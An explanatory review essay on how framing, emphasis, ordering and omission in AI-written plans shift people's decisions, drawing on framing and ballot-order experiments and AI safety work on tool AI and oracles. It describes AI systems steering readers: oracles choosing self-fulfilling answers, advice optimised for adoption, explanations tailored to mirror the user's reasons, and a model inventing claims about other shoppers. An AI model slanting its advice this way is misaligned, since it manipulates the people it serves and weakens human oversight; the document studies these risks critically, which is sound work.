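# How Framing, Ordering and Omission in AI-Written Plans and Recommendations Affect What People Decide

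## What is a presentation effect, and why does it matter for an AI that only writes plans?

People increasingly choose between options described by a language model. Language models, the AI systems behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, learn from text and produce text. A manager asks one for ways to cut costs, a doctor for a comparison of treatments, and a city engineer for ways to deal with flooding. The person still makes the decision, but works from the model's description. Psychologists have known for more than forty years that two true descriptions of the same options can lead people to different choices.

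*Choice Architecture* (Thaler, Sunstein and Balz, 2012) calls anyone who arranges the setting of a decision a "choice architect" and points out that some features that influence decisions go unnoticed. A language model that lists three options in some order, with a paragraph on each, acts as a choice architect whether or not anyone meant it to.

A plan here describes a course of action, what it costs, what it should achieve and what could go wrong. A recommendation also advises adopting it. A presentation effect is a change in what people choose caused by how a text presents the options, not by a change in the options themselves.

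### Two flood plans

Suppose a city asks a language model how to protect its river district and gets two options. Plan A costs 40 million and has a 90% chance of holding for 20 years, but building it closes a bridge for eight months. Plan B costs 55 million, has a 97% chance of holding and closes nothing. A sensible council could pick either, depending on whether it thinks saving 15 million is worth the detours and the higher chance of failure.

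Now suppose the text leans towards plan A. It can do so without a single false sentence.

| Device | What it is | A version that favours plan A |
|---|---|---|
| Framing | Describing the same fact in different words | "A has a 90% chance of holding, B 97%", instead of "A has a 10% chance of failing, B 3%" |
| Emphasis | Giving some true facts more space, detail or warmth than others | Two paragraphs on what the city could do with 15 million, half a line on the bridge |
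| Order | Deciding which option or fact the reader meets first or last | Plan A heads the list, and its price comes before its risks |
| Default | Setting the option that takes effect unless the reader changes it | The draft resolution already names plan A |
| Omission | Leaving out a fact, risk or option that would have mattered | No mention of the bridge |

The framing row shows that a small change in wording can make the same two plans look similar or very different. Success rates of 90% and 97% look close, while failure rates of 10% and 3% show that plan A is more than three times as likely to fail, even though both pairs report the same two facts.

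Any mix of these devices that favours one option is a slant. A slant can come about by accident, from habits of writing. Steering is slanting or persuading on purpose, towards an option that someone other than the reader has chosen. Both differ from false advice, such as a claim that plan A has a 96% chance of holding, which a fact-checker can catch. They also differ from open persuasion, where a writer openly argues that the council ought to choose plan A, so readers at least know someone is arguing with them. A true but slanted plan contains no false claim to catch and doesn't tell readers that it favours an option.

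Omission differs somewhat from the other devices because it changes what the reader knows. A council member who reads "90% chance of holding" can work out the other 10%, read the list from the bottom, or strike plan A from the draft resolution, but she can't work out the bridge closure from a text that never mentions it. Dütting, Hossain and colleagues (2025) build a similar split into a mathematical model in *Information Design with Large Language Models*. Framing shifts the reader's starting belief, while a separate signalling step supplies information that the reader uses to update that belief by the ordinary rules of probability. Omission falls on the information side. An ideally rational reader would ignore a change of wording but could still choose wrongly because a fact was missing, unless something gave her reason to suspect a gap.

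### How researchers measure it

Researchers cannot detect a presentation effect from one reader's choice, because a council member who picks plan A after reading a slanted text might have picked it anyway. They therefore give each of many readers one version of the text at random and compare adoption rates, the share of each group that chooses the plan. Because only chance determines who reads which version, a difference too large to be explained by chance must come from the text.

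The simplest way to report the difference is in percentage points. If 40% of one group adopts plan A and 60% of the other does, the effect is 20 points. Many papers give an odds ratio instead. The odds of adoption are the share who adopt divided by the share who do not, so they are 40/60, or about 0.67, in the first group and 60/40, or 1.5, in the second. The odds ratio is the second group's odds divided by the first group's, which is 2.25.

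Readers were 1.5 times as likely to adopt the plan, not 2.25 times as likely. The same odds ratio can also represent very different shifts. An odds ratio of 2.25 would raise adoption from 90% to about 95%, or from 5% to about 11%.

### Why no version is neutral

There is no neutral text against which to measure slant. Some option has to come first. The writer can give the risk as 90% or as 10%, or give both, but then one number still comes first. A summary of the engineers' files has to leave most of their contents out. Even an order chosen by coin toss, with no purpose behind it, can affect what readers decide. But a writer can make these choices without trying to steer the reader.

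Researchers deal with this in a few ways, most commonly by comparing versions with one another instead of with a baseline. This measures the size of the effect but doesn't show which group chose well. If 40% adopt plan A under one wording and 60% under another, either figure might be closer to what the council would want on reflection.

Another way is to include a dominated option, which is worse than another option in at least one respect and better in none. In the flood example, this could be a plan C that costs 55 million, has a 90% chance of holding and requires the same eight-month closure. Plan A is identical except that it costs 15 million less, so a text that leads more readers to choose plan C harms them whatever their values. Experiments on AI advisers with hidden aims use designs like this. *Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation* (2025), for instance, compared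 a neutral agent with manipulative ones on choices where the best option was known. Such tests are less realistic, because councils mostly face choices like A against B, where neither option is wrong and readers may well be easier to influence.

Cheng, Chan and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing Rhetorical Misalignment in Decision-Making with Language Models*, use an ideal reader as the baseline instead of a neutral text. They subtract the payoff that actual readers get from a text from the payoff that a perfectly rational reader would get from the same information, and call a positive gap "rhetorical misalignment". The definition is clear, but nobody can observe the ideal reader, and for larger tests they have to simulate both kinds of reader with language models.

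Their study with human readers is suggestive, but its results are harder to interpret. In it, 162 people with self-reported medical training answered US medical licensing questions before and after reading an AI's analysis. Accuracy rose from 45.7% to 57.5%, but on average across the models, readers switched from a right answer to a wrong one in 2.81% of cases. One reader did so after the analysis dwelt on hearing loss that a patient with earwax might have without knowing it. The study did not compare different wordings of the same analysis, and the models' own answers were wrong in 35% of trials, so the 2.81% mixes the effect of wording with the effect of the models' errors. Even when the model's answer was right, 5.6% of the readers who had started out right switched to a wrong answer, which is harder to attribute to bad information.

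### The case for AI that only proposes

Presentation effects matter for AI safety because some safety proposals rely on people choosing freely among plans that AI systems write. In an early proposal of this kind, Holden Karnofsky of the charity evaluator GiveWell argued for "tool" AI modeled on Google Maps. The system would score and display the options, and users could do as they liked with the results. In a passage that *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* quotes, Karnofsky saw "no reason to expect intentional trickery or manipulation" in the display.

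The engineer Eric Drexler developed the idea at length in *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019). He pictures advanced AI as a large collection of services with bounded tasks, rather than a single agent with its own goals. One of these services is planning, in which software generates candidate designs, simulates them and scores them, and people choose among them. He argues that competition need not push people out of that role. Speed matters in missile defence and high-frequency trading, but strategies run for years, and a system that could make an excellent decision could just as well offer people an excellent set of options.

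Drexler also saw that advice can manipulate, and the answer he gives turns on what designers optimise the advice for. Write *p* for the chance that the council adopts a plan after reading a given text, *V* for the value of the outcome if it does, and *V₀* for the value if it does not. A system built to produce good results maximises

*p* × *V* + (1 − *p*) × *V₀*

and so gains from any wording that raises *p*, as long as it rates its own plan above the alternative. Drexler expects such a system to distort its account of costs, benefits and risks. A system built to produce good results *given that the client adopts the advice* maximises *V* alone. The chance of adoption has dropped out of the formula, and with it the payoff for pushing. Such a system could offer a menu of options, none of them dominated, each with its projected costs, benefits and risks.

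The argument is sound but has limits. Drexler himself notes that where developers compete for customers, the most popular systems may be those that optimise advice "for seduction rather than value".

Taking *p* out of the formula makes the system indifferent between wordings, so it may still choose a slanted one. The slant of the text the council reads will then depend on what shaped the model's writing habits, which today come partly from human raters. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) notes that training on human feedback rewards outputs for their effect on the evaluators' preferences, which looks more like Drexler's bad case than the good one.

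In later work, Drexler adds more structure to the proposal. Several models propose competing plans, other models criticise them, people choose with the critics' help, and separate systems carry out the work in small steps. *Framework for a Hypercapable World* restates this division of labour. This arrangement should help especially with omissions, since a rival or critic can point out what a plan leaves out. Drexler also remarks that poorly explained plans are good candidates for rejection. That is true, but a well-explained plan can still be slanted, and so can the critics' reports.

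### The reply: showing text is an action

Researchers who study "oracles", AI systems that can only answer questions, have long pointed out that these systems can still affect the world through their answers. *Safe Uses of AI Oracles* (Armstrong and O'Rourke, 2017) notes that this is true even if the AI is perfectly confined. *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (Holtman, 2021) makes the same point formally, by modelling an oracle as an agent whose every action is to display some text on a screen. Choosing how to phrase an answer is then a choice of action, and an oracle that seeks the answer most likely to come true may well pick a phrasing that makes it come true.

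In *Reply to Holden on 'Tool AI'*, Eliezer Yudkowsky argues against Karnofsky that showing the user a plan involves modelling the user, predicting what they will believe after each possible explanation, and choosing among "explanation-actions" on that basis. He says these steps become clear when "show the user a plan" is written as a procedure, though the phrase sounds harmless in English. He repeats an example from a commenter, Viliam_Bur, in which a patient asks an oracle for the cheapest way to get rid of a disease. The oracle replies that he will certainly die soon, and the patient despairs and ends his life, which makes the answer accurate at no cost.

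Requiring the oracle to make its plans understandable does not obviously help. The full reason for a chess computer's move is a tree of billions of positions, so any explanation a person can read has to select from it and omit the rest. *Fundamental Impossibility Results in AI Safety* (2026) still lists as a fundamental difficulty with oracles that advice changes the outcomes it is meant to inform.

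The two camps disagree less than they seem to. Drexler accepts that oracles inevitably affect the world through their clients' actions. Yudkowsky grants that human approval achieves something, though he admits he hasn't made much progress on saying precisely what. They disagree about whether removing the system's reason to influence people reduces that influence enough.

### Counterfactual oracles

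The best-known attempt to remove that reason is the counterfactual oracle of Armstrong and O'Rourke. People ask the oracle to predict a measurable quantity, say the height of the river next spring. Usually the oracle shuts down with a reward of zero, and people read its answer only afterwards. Occasionally, at random, there is an "erasure" instead, in which nobody ever sees the answer and an automatic system later checks the prediction against the river's actual height and rewards the oracle for accuracy. The reward is *I* × *S*, where *S* is the accuracy score and *I* is 1 in an erasure and 0 otherwise.

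The oracle can therefore earn a reward only when nobody reads its prediction, so it gains nothing by manipulating readers. Its best answer is the value it expects the quantity to take if nobody reads the prediction. *Modeling AGI Safety Frameworks with Causal Influence Diagrams* (2019) reaches the same result with a graph of the incentives, in which the actual state of the world no longer affects the reward, so the oracle has no incentive to influence that state.

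In a small experiment, Armstrong and O'Rourke found that showing people a prediction can make it less accurate. They trained a simple network to predict the profits of 26 fictional companies. Predictions that people could see were partly self-fulfilling. A company's profit became 70% of what it would otherwise have been plus 60% of the forecast, so a company on course for a profit of 6, with a forecast of 6, ended up with 7.8. The network's error stayed above zero for the predictions people read, which are the ones that matter, even though it fell to zero for those nobody read.

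The difficulty is worse for the flood plans, because to score the answer to "will plan A hold for 20 years?", the city would have to build plan A without reading the advice and then wait. Holtman avoids real erasures by having the oracle plan as if its users always saw a blank screen, but then it must learn to predict a situation that never naturally occurs in its records. Armstrong and O'Rourke's other design limits the oracle to a short list of safe answers. An answer of just "A" or "B" leaves no room for framing, but it also gives the council nothing to check. They also warn against questions where naming an answer makes it likely to come true, which is what a recommendation is meant to do.

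Heitzig (2026), in *Unbiased Canonical Set-Valued Oracles via Lattice Theory*, rejects asking an oracle what would happen if nobody read its answer. People consult an oracle so that its answer can influence them, and once they have read it, a forecast for a world in which they hadn't describes the wrong world. For Heitzig, the real danger is that the oracle can choose which influence to have. Suppose a founder asks how likely her company is to succeed, and announcing 10% would make 10% come true while announcing 90% would make 90% come true. An oracle that picks between them is deciding her future. Heitzig would have it report the smallest set of probabilities that contains exactly the values that could result from people acting on the set or on any part of it. The answer would still influence the founder, but a rule laid down in advance would determine it, leaving the oracle no choice. This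 works for probabilities, but nobody has a comparable rule for prose.

The newest design, from Bengio and colleagues, trains a predictor on a fixed body of data and never rewards or penalises it for the effects of its released answers. The design treats releasing an answer as an action, so a guardrail first estimates the likely harms. When several answers would each come true because they were released, separate code picks one using criteria that people can audit. Under stated assumptions, Bengio and colleagues prove a bound on the probability that training produces a dangerous predictor. The proof covers harms that require many coordinated errors, so it does not cover a single flood plan that leans towards A.

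All of these designs work on the system's motives. How much a given text sways a given reader is a separate question, and the value of leaving the choice to people depends on the answer. If rewriting the description of plan A shifts adoption by two points, the council's choice is a real safeguard, even against a writer with bad aims. If the shift is forty points and most of it remains after expert review, the choice is a much weaker safeguard. In expert review, someone with relevant training checks the plan and can edit, reject or approve it before the council adopts it. The share of the shift that remains after review is the survival ratio. Reviewers may correct the slant, or they may show automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking. Theory does not settle how robust the human choice is, but experiments can.

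## Does the wording of a recommendation change which option people choose?

The best-known evidence that it does comes from a classroom questionnaire about an epidemic. Tversky and Kahneman (1981), in *The Framing of Decisions and the Psychology of Choice*, asked students at Stanford and the University of British Columbia to imagine a disease likely to kill 600 people and to choose between two programmes against it. One group of 152 read these options:

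- Programme A saves 200 people.
- Programme B has a 1/3 chance of saving all 600 and a 2/3 chance of saving nobody.

Another group of 155 read these:

- Under programme C, 400 people die.
- Under programme D, there is a 1/3 chance that nobody dies and a 2/3 chance that all 600 die.

Programmes A and C are the same, and both save 200 of the 600 people for certain. B and D are also the same, and both give a one-third chance of saving all 600 and a two-thirds chance of saving no one, so the expected number of survivors is again 200. Yet 72% of people chose the certain programme when the outcomes were described as lives saved, and only 22% did when they were described as deaths. Tversky and Kahneman saw the same reversal among university faculty and physicians.

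A person can reasonably prefer either certainty or the gamble, but a preference that changes with the wording is harder to defend.

Their explanation, prospect theory, holds that people judge outcomes as gains or losses from a reference point, and that each further unit of gain or loss matters less than the one before. In a later version, they valued a gain of *x* at *x*^0.88 and a loss of *x* at −2.25 × *x*^0.88. If the reader's reference point is "everyone dies", 200 certain survivors are worth about 106 and a one-third chance of 600 about 93, so she prefers the certain option. If it is "nobody dies", 400 certain deaths are worth about −438 and a two-thirds chance of 600 about −418, so she prefers the gamble. (The full theory also adjusts the probabilities, which this calculation doesn't.) The factor of 2.25 gives losses more weight than gains, but it doesn't affect the choice here because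 it multiplies both options in the second comparison. The preference reverses because the wording changes the reference point and each additional life saved or lost counts for less.

Another of their problems led most people to choose a pair of options that was worse than another available pair whatever happened. They asked 150 people to make two choices, one between a sure gain of $240 and a 25% chance of winning $1,000, the other between a sure loss of $750 and a 75% chance of losing $1,000. The most common pair, chosen by 73%, was the sure gain with the risky loss, which together give a 25% chance of winning $240 and a 75% chance of losing $760. Only 3% chose the risky gain with the sure loss, which give a 25% chance of winning $250 and a 75% chance of losing $750, a result $10 better in either case. When 86 other people were shown the combined figures for each pair, all of them chose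 the better one. The original version was accurate and complete, but it split one decision into two, as plans with several parts routinely do.

### How well the effect has held up

The disease problem has replicated well, though at about half its original size. *A Systematic Review of Risky-Choice Framing Effects* (Kühberger, 2023) gathers the estimates, most of them as Cohen's *d*, the gap between two groups' averages divided by the typical spread within a group. Kühberger's 1998 meta-analysis, with about 30,000 participants, put the effect at 0.31. A 2018 successor put it at 0.52, even after correcting for journals' tendency to publish only positive results, a correction that usually shrinks an effect. Many Labs, which reran the problem in many laboratories and counted every result, found 0.60. A survey of more than 100,000 people in 49 countries found 0.61 on a closely related scale, on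 which the original experiment would score about 1.05.

A meta-analysis of more than 40 studies close to the original found that 63% of people chose the certain option under the "saved" wording and 41% under the "die" wording, a gap of 22 points. A later project varied the numbers, the subject (people, animals, crops, money), the layout and the order of the options, and still found an average gap of about 26 points.

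Part of the framing effect may come from what each description leaves out. "200 people will be saved" doesn't mention the other 400, whereas the description of the gamble always gives both possible outcomes. Kühberger describes a 2001 experiment by the political scientist James Druckman in which the certain option read "200 people will be saved and 400 people will die", and the framing effect disappeared. *Risky-Choice Framing Effects Result Partly From Mismatched Option Descriptions* tested 81 variants of the problem on 906 people online and 521 students. The effect was smaller when the descriptions were more evenly matched, but it was still considerable.

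### Framing a single attribute

The disease problem is an example of risky-choice framing, where the wording changes how people compare a sure option with a gamble. Most sentences in a plan simply describe one property of one option, the way a butcher's label describes beef as 75% lean instead of 25% fat. *All Frames Are Not Created Equal* (Levin, Schneider and Gaeth, 1998) calls this attribute framing and separates it from risky-choice framing and from goal framing, which stresses either the benefits of acting or the drawbacks of not acting. Much later work follows this typology.

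The evidence on attribute framing is more limited. Kühberger calls it mostly positive but knows of no meta-analysis that covers the whole field. A meta-analysis of 25 food studies found that positive wording strongly affected people's attitudes (*d* = 0.82) but barely affected what they intended to do (*d* = 0.05). For goal framing, the effects on persuasion are around 0.10, small enough that Kühberger doubts they are worth much.

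Attribute framing can matter a great deal, though, when researchers measure choices directly. In an experiment in *Replication Rate, Framing, and Format Affect Attitudes and Decisions about Science Claims*, people chose between two invented drugs after reading how often scientists had replicated a finding. When the replication rate was 92%, the positive wording led 93% of readers to favour the drug Trocamazor, compared with 42% for the negative wording. When the rate was 8%, the gap shrank to 8 points, too small to distinguish from chance. Writing the rate as "4 of 10" instead of a percentage did not remove the effect, as 82% chose the drug under one wording and 36% under the other. Each group had only about 50 or 60 people, so the exact gaps are uncertain, but five of the six comparisons were far too large to attribute to chance.

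Wording may affect choice partly by changing which reasons people think of first. *A meta analysis of query theory*, which covers 27 papers, found that the frame changes the order in which people think of arguments for each option (*d* = 0.34) and that this order partly explains the frame's effect on choice. A reader who has just seen "90% chance of holding" starts by thinking of reasons the plan will work, and has less attention left for reasons it might fail.

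### A language model describes coffee and hotels

People wrote all of those texts, choosing each word for an experiment. Researchers studying how AI systems phrase their explanations had mostly asked what users thought of the system. *Do Expressions Change Decisions?* (2025) described the effect on decisions as still largely unexplored.

Halimeh, Jannach and Müller (2026), in *Nudging Sustainable Choices through LLM-Generated Recommendation Explanations*, tested whether wording affects choice in two online experiments. In one, 262 people chose an instant coffee, and in the other, 267 chose a hotel in Vienna. Each person stated preferences, such as a dark roast or a pool, then saw four items in random order that matched those preferences about equally well. Two of the four had a verified green attribute, either sustainable packaging (coffees) or an environmental certificate (hotels). With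 no other influence, people should choose a greener item about half the time.

Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote a two-sentence explanation for every item. Each person was randomly assigned to one of four groups, which differed in how the model treated the green attribute.

| Group | What the explanation did with the green attribute | Share choosing a greener item | Odds ratio against the plain statement (95% confidence interval) |
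|---|---|---|---|
| Preferences only | Left it out | 51% | |
| Plain statement | Named it and moved on | 54% | 1 |
| Consequences | Described the good it does, such as less landfill waste | 69% | 2.21 (1.31 to 3.73) |
| Social norm | Reported that similar customers had chosen the item for it | 67% | 1.75 (1.05 to 2.93) |

Naming the attribute plainly had no detectable effect on the odds of a greener choice compared with leaving it out (odds ratio 1.08, 0.66 to 1.77). Describing its consequences or citing a norm roughly doubled the odds, with odds ratios of 2.39 (1.43 to 3.99) and 1.89 (1.14 to 3.15) respectively. The share of greener choices rose by 13 to 18 percentage points, depending on the comparison. Results were similar for coffee and hotels, but with about 65 people per group in each experiment, only a large difference between the two could have been detected.

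Readers would have had trouble noticing how the wording affected them. People in the consequences group rated the choice 0.84 points easier on a seven-point scale than people who read only about preferences, and were just as satisfied with it. The plain statement made people rate the explanations as more useful but did not change what they picked. Asking readers is therefore a poor way to find out whether a text helped or influenced them.

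The social-norm result is the weaker evidence for an effect of wording, because the messages included invented claims about other shoppers, which are false advice and not just a change in phrasing. The model's prompt contained the customer's preferences and the item's attributes, but no figures on what other customers had bought, so the model had no basis for writing that shoppers had "widely chosen" a coffee for its packaging. Halimeh and colleagues checked the environmental claims against the verified attribute and found 99.2% of them supported, but that check did not cover claims about other shoppers.

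The consequences version is closer to a true slant, but it also explains the benefits of recyclable packaging, which the plain version doesn't. In this report's terms, it mixes framing with emphasis. It is also longer, at about 37 words compared with 29, but length alone doesn't seem to explain the result, since people who read the preferences-only texts, which averaged 34 words, still chose at chance level.

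The effect may be smaller elsewhere because the choices were hypothetical, the items carried no prices or real brands, and the recommender had removed most other reasons to prefer one item over another. All three groups that read about the green attribute also saw a green badge on those items. The badge can't explain the differences between those groups, but text alone had markedly weaker effects in a pilot, and most written plans have no badge.

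### Explanations matched to the reader

A language model can also choose which reasons to show to which person. Yang, Kagawa and Baba (2026), in *Do User-Aligned Explanations Steer Human Decisions?*, tested what happens when it shows people their own reasons. Their 167 participants first made a series of judgments without help, from which the researchers inferred each person's criteria. In 50 further trials, participants made a judgment, saw an AI's prediction with an explanation, and then gave a final answer. The prediction was always the AI's real one. The explanation was a mixture:

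(1 − α) × the AI's criteria + α × the participant's criteria

The explanation reflected what had driven the prediction at α = 0 and what the participant already cared about at α = 1. Participants didn't know about the adjustment until afterwards.

The three tasks were to predict whether someone earns more than $50,000 a year, whether a defendant will reoffend within two years, and whether someone would like a second date. In the income and dating tasks, people agreed with the AI significantly more often once α reached 0.75, though in the dating task agreement rose as early as 0.25. In the reoffending task, agreement did not change significantly, but trust and satisfaction increased. Yang and colleagues write that matching the explanation to the user in this high-stakes task mainly raised such ratings "without improving decisions".

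That last result is only partly reassuring. People judged defendants no differently, but they thought better of the system even though its explanations had become less accurate, and they may check it less next time. Matching also made participants more alike in how easily the explanations swayed them, so a group of reviewers would offer less protection than its size suggests.

An explanation that presents the reader's reasons as the AI's own misrepresents the AI, even when every fact it cites about the defendant is true, so checking it against the case file would not reveal the problem. When asked afterwards, 71.8% of participants found adjusting explanations this way unacceptable in high-stakes settings, and 95.2% thought the system should disclose it in those settings.

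Explanations can influence people's judgments even when no one has adjusted them. In *The explanation makes sense* (2026), people judged news articles for bias with help from a GPT model. They tended to agree with the model's explanations, especially those that cited specific evidence from the article, and grew more confident even when the model's verdict differed from the reference label.

### Can it be reasonable to respond to a frame?

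Tversky and Kahneman treated the reversal as a failure of rationality. The psychologists Craig McKenzie and Jonathan Nelson objected that listeners can learn different things from two logically equivalent descriptions, because speakers don't choose between them at random. People tend to call a half-filled glass "half full" if it was empty before and "half empty" if it was full. A listener who hears "half full" can therefore reasonably guess that the glass was empty before.

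Sher and McKenzie (2006) call two frames "information equivalent" only if a listener can infer nothing relevant to the choice from which one the speaker uses. If the frames are not equivalent in this sense, responding to the difference between them is not irrational. *On glasses half full or half empty* adds that researchers have to settle what a reader reasonably takes an option to mean before they can call the choice irrational. For example, someone who reads "200 people will be saved" as "at least 200" faces a different problem from someone who reads "400 people will die".

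The objection is strong for attribute framing between people. An engineer who writes "10% chance of failure" may well be signalling that 10% is high for a flood wall. The objection is much weaker for the two-part gamble, where people could see every payoff and 73% still picked a dominated pair.

How much a reader should infer from an AI writer's framing depends on why the model chose it. Suppose engineers write "chance of holding" about 80% of the plans they think sound and 30% of the plans that worry them, and that half of all plans are sound. A council member who reads the phrase in an engineer's recommendation should raise her confidence that the plan is sound from 50% to 0.40 / (0.40 + 0.15), or about 73%. Now suppose a language model writes "chance of holding" about every plan, sound or not. The phrase is then no evidence that the plan is sound, and she should stay at 50%. If she interprets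 it as she would an engineer's phrase, she will be 23 points too confident, and she will make the same error with every plan the model describes.

The coffee and hotel experiments come close to this case. A prompt set the frame, and customers were randomly assigned to prompts, so the difference in wording between groups carried no information about which item was better. The wording still shifted choices by 15 points. The customers may have been misled by a habit that was sensible given that they could not know how the frame was chosen.

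It is harder to know what readers can infer from the wording of a model that nobody has told to slant its answers. The model learned from human text and may have picked up human habits of framing. If so, readers could infer some of what they would from a person's choice of "half full" over "half empty". Training that rewards whatever raters like would make that inference less reliable. To find out, researchers would need to give a model the same fact against different backgrounds, such as a 10% failure rate where 2% is normal and where 30% is normal, and check whether its wording changes with the background as a person's does.

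When a system chooses its emphasis to influence readers, they can't use that emphasis to judge how strong each reason is. Fukuchi and Yamada (2024) review their own work on such a system in *Should XAI Nudge Human Decisions with Explanation Biasing?* The system predicts how showing or stressing each explanation will influence the user, then chooses what to show and stress so as to guide the user towards the decision the AI suggests. This is meant to improve decisions, but users can learn from the emphasis only which option the AI favours, which they already know from the suggestion. A user who treats the suggestion and the emphasis as two separate reasons counts the same evidence twice.

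McKenzie and Nelson's objection is that readers may be responding sensibly to the wording, but the effect can still be harmful. If anything, their objection explains why fluent AI-written text could be so effective at influencing choices, because readers approach it with habits that served them well with people.

### What this means for the flood plans

The disease problem applies only loosely here because it depends on the appeal of a sure thing, and neither flood plan is certain to hold. Attribute framing is a closer match, and the drug experiment suggests that describing a plan as having a "90% chance of holding" could lead to quite different votes than describing it as having a "10% chance of failing".

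The consequences wording had an odds ratio of 2.21. If 40% of readers would adopt plan A after a plain description, this means about 60% would adopt it after a text that dwells on what the council could do with the 15 million it saves, with a confidence interval of 47% to 71%. The same odds ratio changes far fewer readers' choices when nearly all of them already prefer the same plan. Wording therefore matters most when readers are divided, which is also when a council is most likely to ask for advice.

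I don't expect the figure to carry over exactly to real plans, whose writers are more constrained than the experimenters were in some ways and less constrained in others.

The effect should be smaller for the council, because its members know the price of each plan, have opponents in the room and will have to live with the result. But the length of a plan could make the effect larger, since a plan can run to twenty pages and the coffee customers read only two sentences per item.

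Describing an outcome as certain can draw people to it even when it depends on an uncertain earlier step. Tversky and Kahneman tested this with a two-stage gamble. People had a 25% chance of reaching the second stage, where they would get either a sure $30 or an 80% chance of $45, and they had to choose in advance. Of this group, 74% chose the sure $30. Another group was offered the same overall odds in one step, a 25% chance of $30 or a 20% chance of $45, and only 42% chose the $30. Anyone who chose the $30 had a 25% chance of getting it in either version. A flood plan offering "guaranteed protection once the state approves the funding" has the same structure, and a reader has to multiply by the chance of approval to see how likely the protection is.

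## Does it matter which option or piece of information comes first?

Order matters when readers know little about the options or stop reading before the end, and much less otherwise. Psychologists call an advantage for early items primacy and an advantage for late ones recency. Anchoring is the tendency to adjust too little from a first figure or impression after learning more. For example, a council member who first reads that plan A costs 40 million may find plan B's 55 million expensive. If she had first read that plan B has a 97% chance of working, plan A's 90% might have looked weak.

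### Lists and texts

Even when people can read options in any order and compare them side by side, as on a menu, the listed order affects what they choose, mainly because they stop looking before they have read every option. If everyone compared all the options on their merits, order would have no effect. *Estimating Causal Effects of Ballot Order from a Randomized Natural Experiment* (Ho and Imai, 2008) describes a voter who reads the next name only if the expected benefit of knowing about another candidate exceeds the effort.

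Suppose 5% of readers adopt the first of two flood plans they see without reading the other, and the rest read both and split evenly. Plan A then gets 52.5% when it comes first and 47.5% when it comes second. This 5-point order effect equals the share of readers who stopped early, and it would be the same size even if those who read both strongly preferred one plan.

Order can also affect people who read a text to the end, because they interpret each statement in the light of earlier ones. The psychologist Solomon Asch demonstrated this in a classic 1946 experiment, which *On Psychology of AI* (2025) adapts for language models. He described a person with the same adjectives in different orders, and people formed a better impression when the favourable ones came first. Reading every word doesn't remove this effect, whereas looking at every item on a menu should remove most of the effect of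 stopping early.

### Ballots and reading lists

California draws the letters of the alphabet in random order before each election and lists candidates in that order, so chance decides who comes first. In *Alphabet Soup*, Freeder, de Benedictis-Kessner and Bernhard (2025) used this to study 29,076 local elections between 1995 and 2021. Candidates listed first won 33% of the vote on average and the others 22.9%. Most of that gap exists because candidates in small races are more likely to be listed first (half are in a two-person race, compared with an eighth in an eight-person race) and get a larger share of the vote anyway. Once Freeder and colleagues accounted for the number of candidates, coming first added 1.3 to 1.5 percentage points to a candidate's vote share.

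Being listed first on the ballot also raised a candidate's chance of winning by 4.7 to 5.8 percentage points, because a small gain in votes can decide a close race. *On the Causes and Consequences of Ballot Order Effects* (Meredith and Salant, 2012) found a similar advantage of 4 to 5 points in California city council and school board elections. The advantage was larger in races with more candidates.

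The effect of being listed first depends heavily on what voters already know. In the local elections, it was largest for offices such as treasurer, clerk and school board, and too small to distinguish from chance for prominent ones such as mayor. Ho and Imai found a sharper contrast in statewide races between 1978 and 2002. In general elections, being listed first changed Democrats' vote share by 0.05 percentage points and Republicans' by −0.06, neither distinguishable from zero. In primaries, where all the candidates for a nomination belong to the same party and voters can't use party labels to choose between them, it added about 2 points for candidates of either party.

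Ho and Imai also explain why an earlier study estimated that George W. Bush gained more than 9 percentage points in California in 2000 from being listed first instead of last. The state draws a random order of the alphabet once per election, then rotates the names through its 80 assembly districts. The districts that listed Bush first happened to have more registered Republicans than those that listed him last. Ballot order couldn't have caused that difference, because voters register before they see the ballot. Comparing the districts that listed him first with all the others reduced the estimate to about 1 point, which could easily be due to chance.

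Order has larger effects in reading lists, though choosing what to read is a lower-stakes decision. The National Bureau of Economic Research (NBER), an American research organisation, emails a list of its new economics papers to more than 23,000 subscribers every Monday. For years, papers were listed in the order staff finished processing them, which was effectively random. *It's Good to Be First* (Feenberg, Ganguli and colleagues, 2017) found that the top paper got about 33% more views, 29% more downloads and 27% more citations. The citation estimate is much less certain than the other two, and the true increase could be anywhere from almost nothing to more than 50%.

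The last paper on the list also gained views and downloads, which fits readers skimming and noticing a few prominent positions better than readers steadily losing interest as they move down the list. Subscribers with academic email addresses were only slightly less affected than the full readership, so professional interest in the subject did little to reduce the effect. But opening an abstract takes almost no effort and doesn't stop anyone from opening another, so the 33% measures attention more than preference. A council picking one flood plan faces a choice more like the voters'.

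### An AI summary before or after the reviews

Amazon shows shoppers an AI-written summary of customer reviews before the reviews themselves. *First Impressions* (Wang, Goyal and colleagues, 2026) tested whether this placement matters in a preregistered experiment, meaning that the researchers recorded their hypotheses and main analyses in advance. They asked 278 adults in the United States to imagine buying four products for a friend: a camera, a dog leash, a changing table and garbage bags. Participants saw each product in three stages.

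1. Participants read Amazon's product description.
2. They read either the AI summary or four customer reviews.
3. They read whichever of the two they had not yet seen.

After each stage, participants rated how they felt about the product and how likely they were to buy it, both on five-point scales. They were randomly assigned to see either the summary or the reviews first, and the order stayed the same for all four products. The summary and the reviews could each be positive or negative, and each participant saw all four combinations. To make the summaries comparable, Wang and colleagues took Amazon's real ones and reversed the judgments, so that "easy to set up" became "hard to set up". The reviews were real, with four or five stars for positive ones and one or two for negative ones.

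A source's influence was measured as the change in rating immediately after it appeared, with movement in the source's direction counted as positive. On average, an AI summary moved attitudes by 0.64 points and purchase intent by 0.61, where one point is the distance between neighbouring answers on the scale. When the summary came before the reviews, the average influence of a source was 0.250 points higher for attitude and 0.221 higher for purchase intent.

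Those two figures are averages over summaries and reviews. Coming first added about 0.50 points to a summary's influence on attitude and 0.44 to its influence on purchase intent, while reviews had about the same influence in either position. This comparison was exploratory and needs repeating, but it matters for interpreting the experiment. If people simply favoured whatever they read first, putting the summary first would have raised its influence and lowered that of the reviews, leaving both averages near zero.

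Negative summaries moved people much more than positive ones, above all when they came first. The fitted model gives these shifts in attitude for someone with an average earlier rating:

| AI summary | Read before the reviews | Read after the reviews |
|---|---|---|
| Negative | 1.48 points | 0.62 points |
| Positive | 0.30 points | 0.16 points |

Part of this gap may arise because participants had just read the seller's description, which probably left more room for their opinion to fall than to rise. Real summaries are also milder than the altered ones, so the largest figure probably overstates the effect on shoppers.

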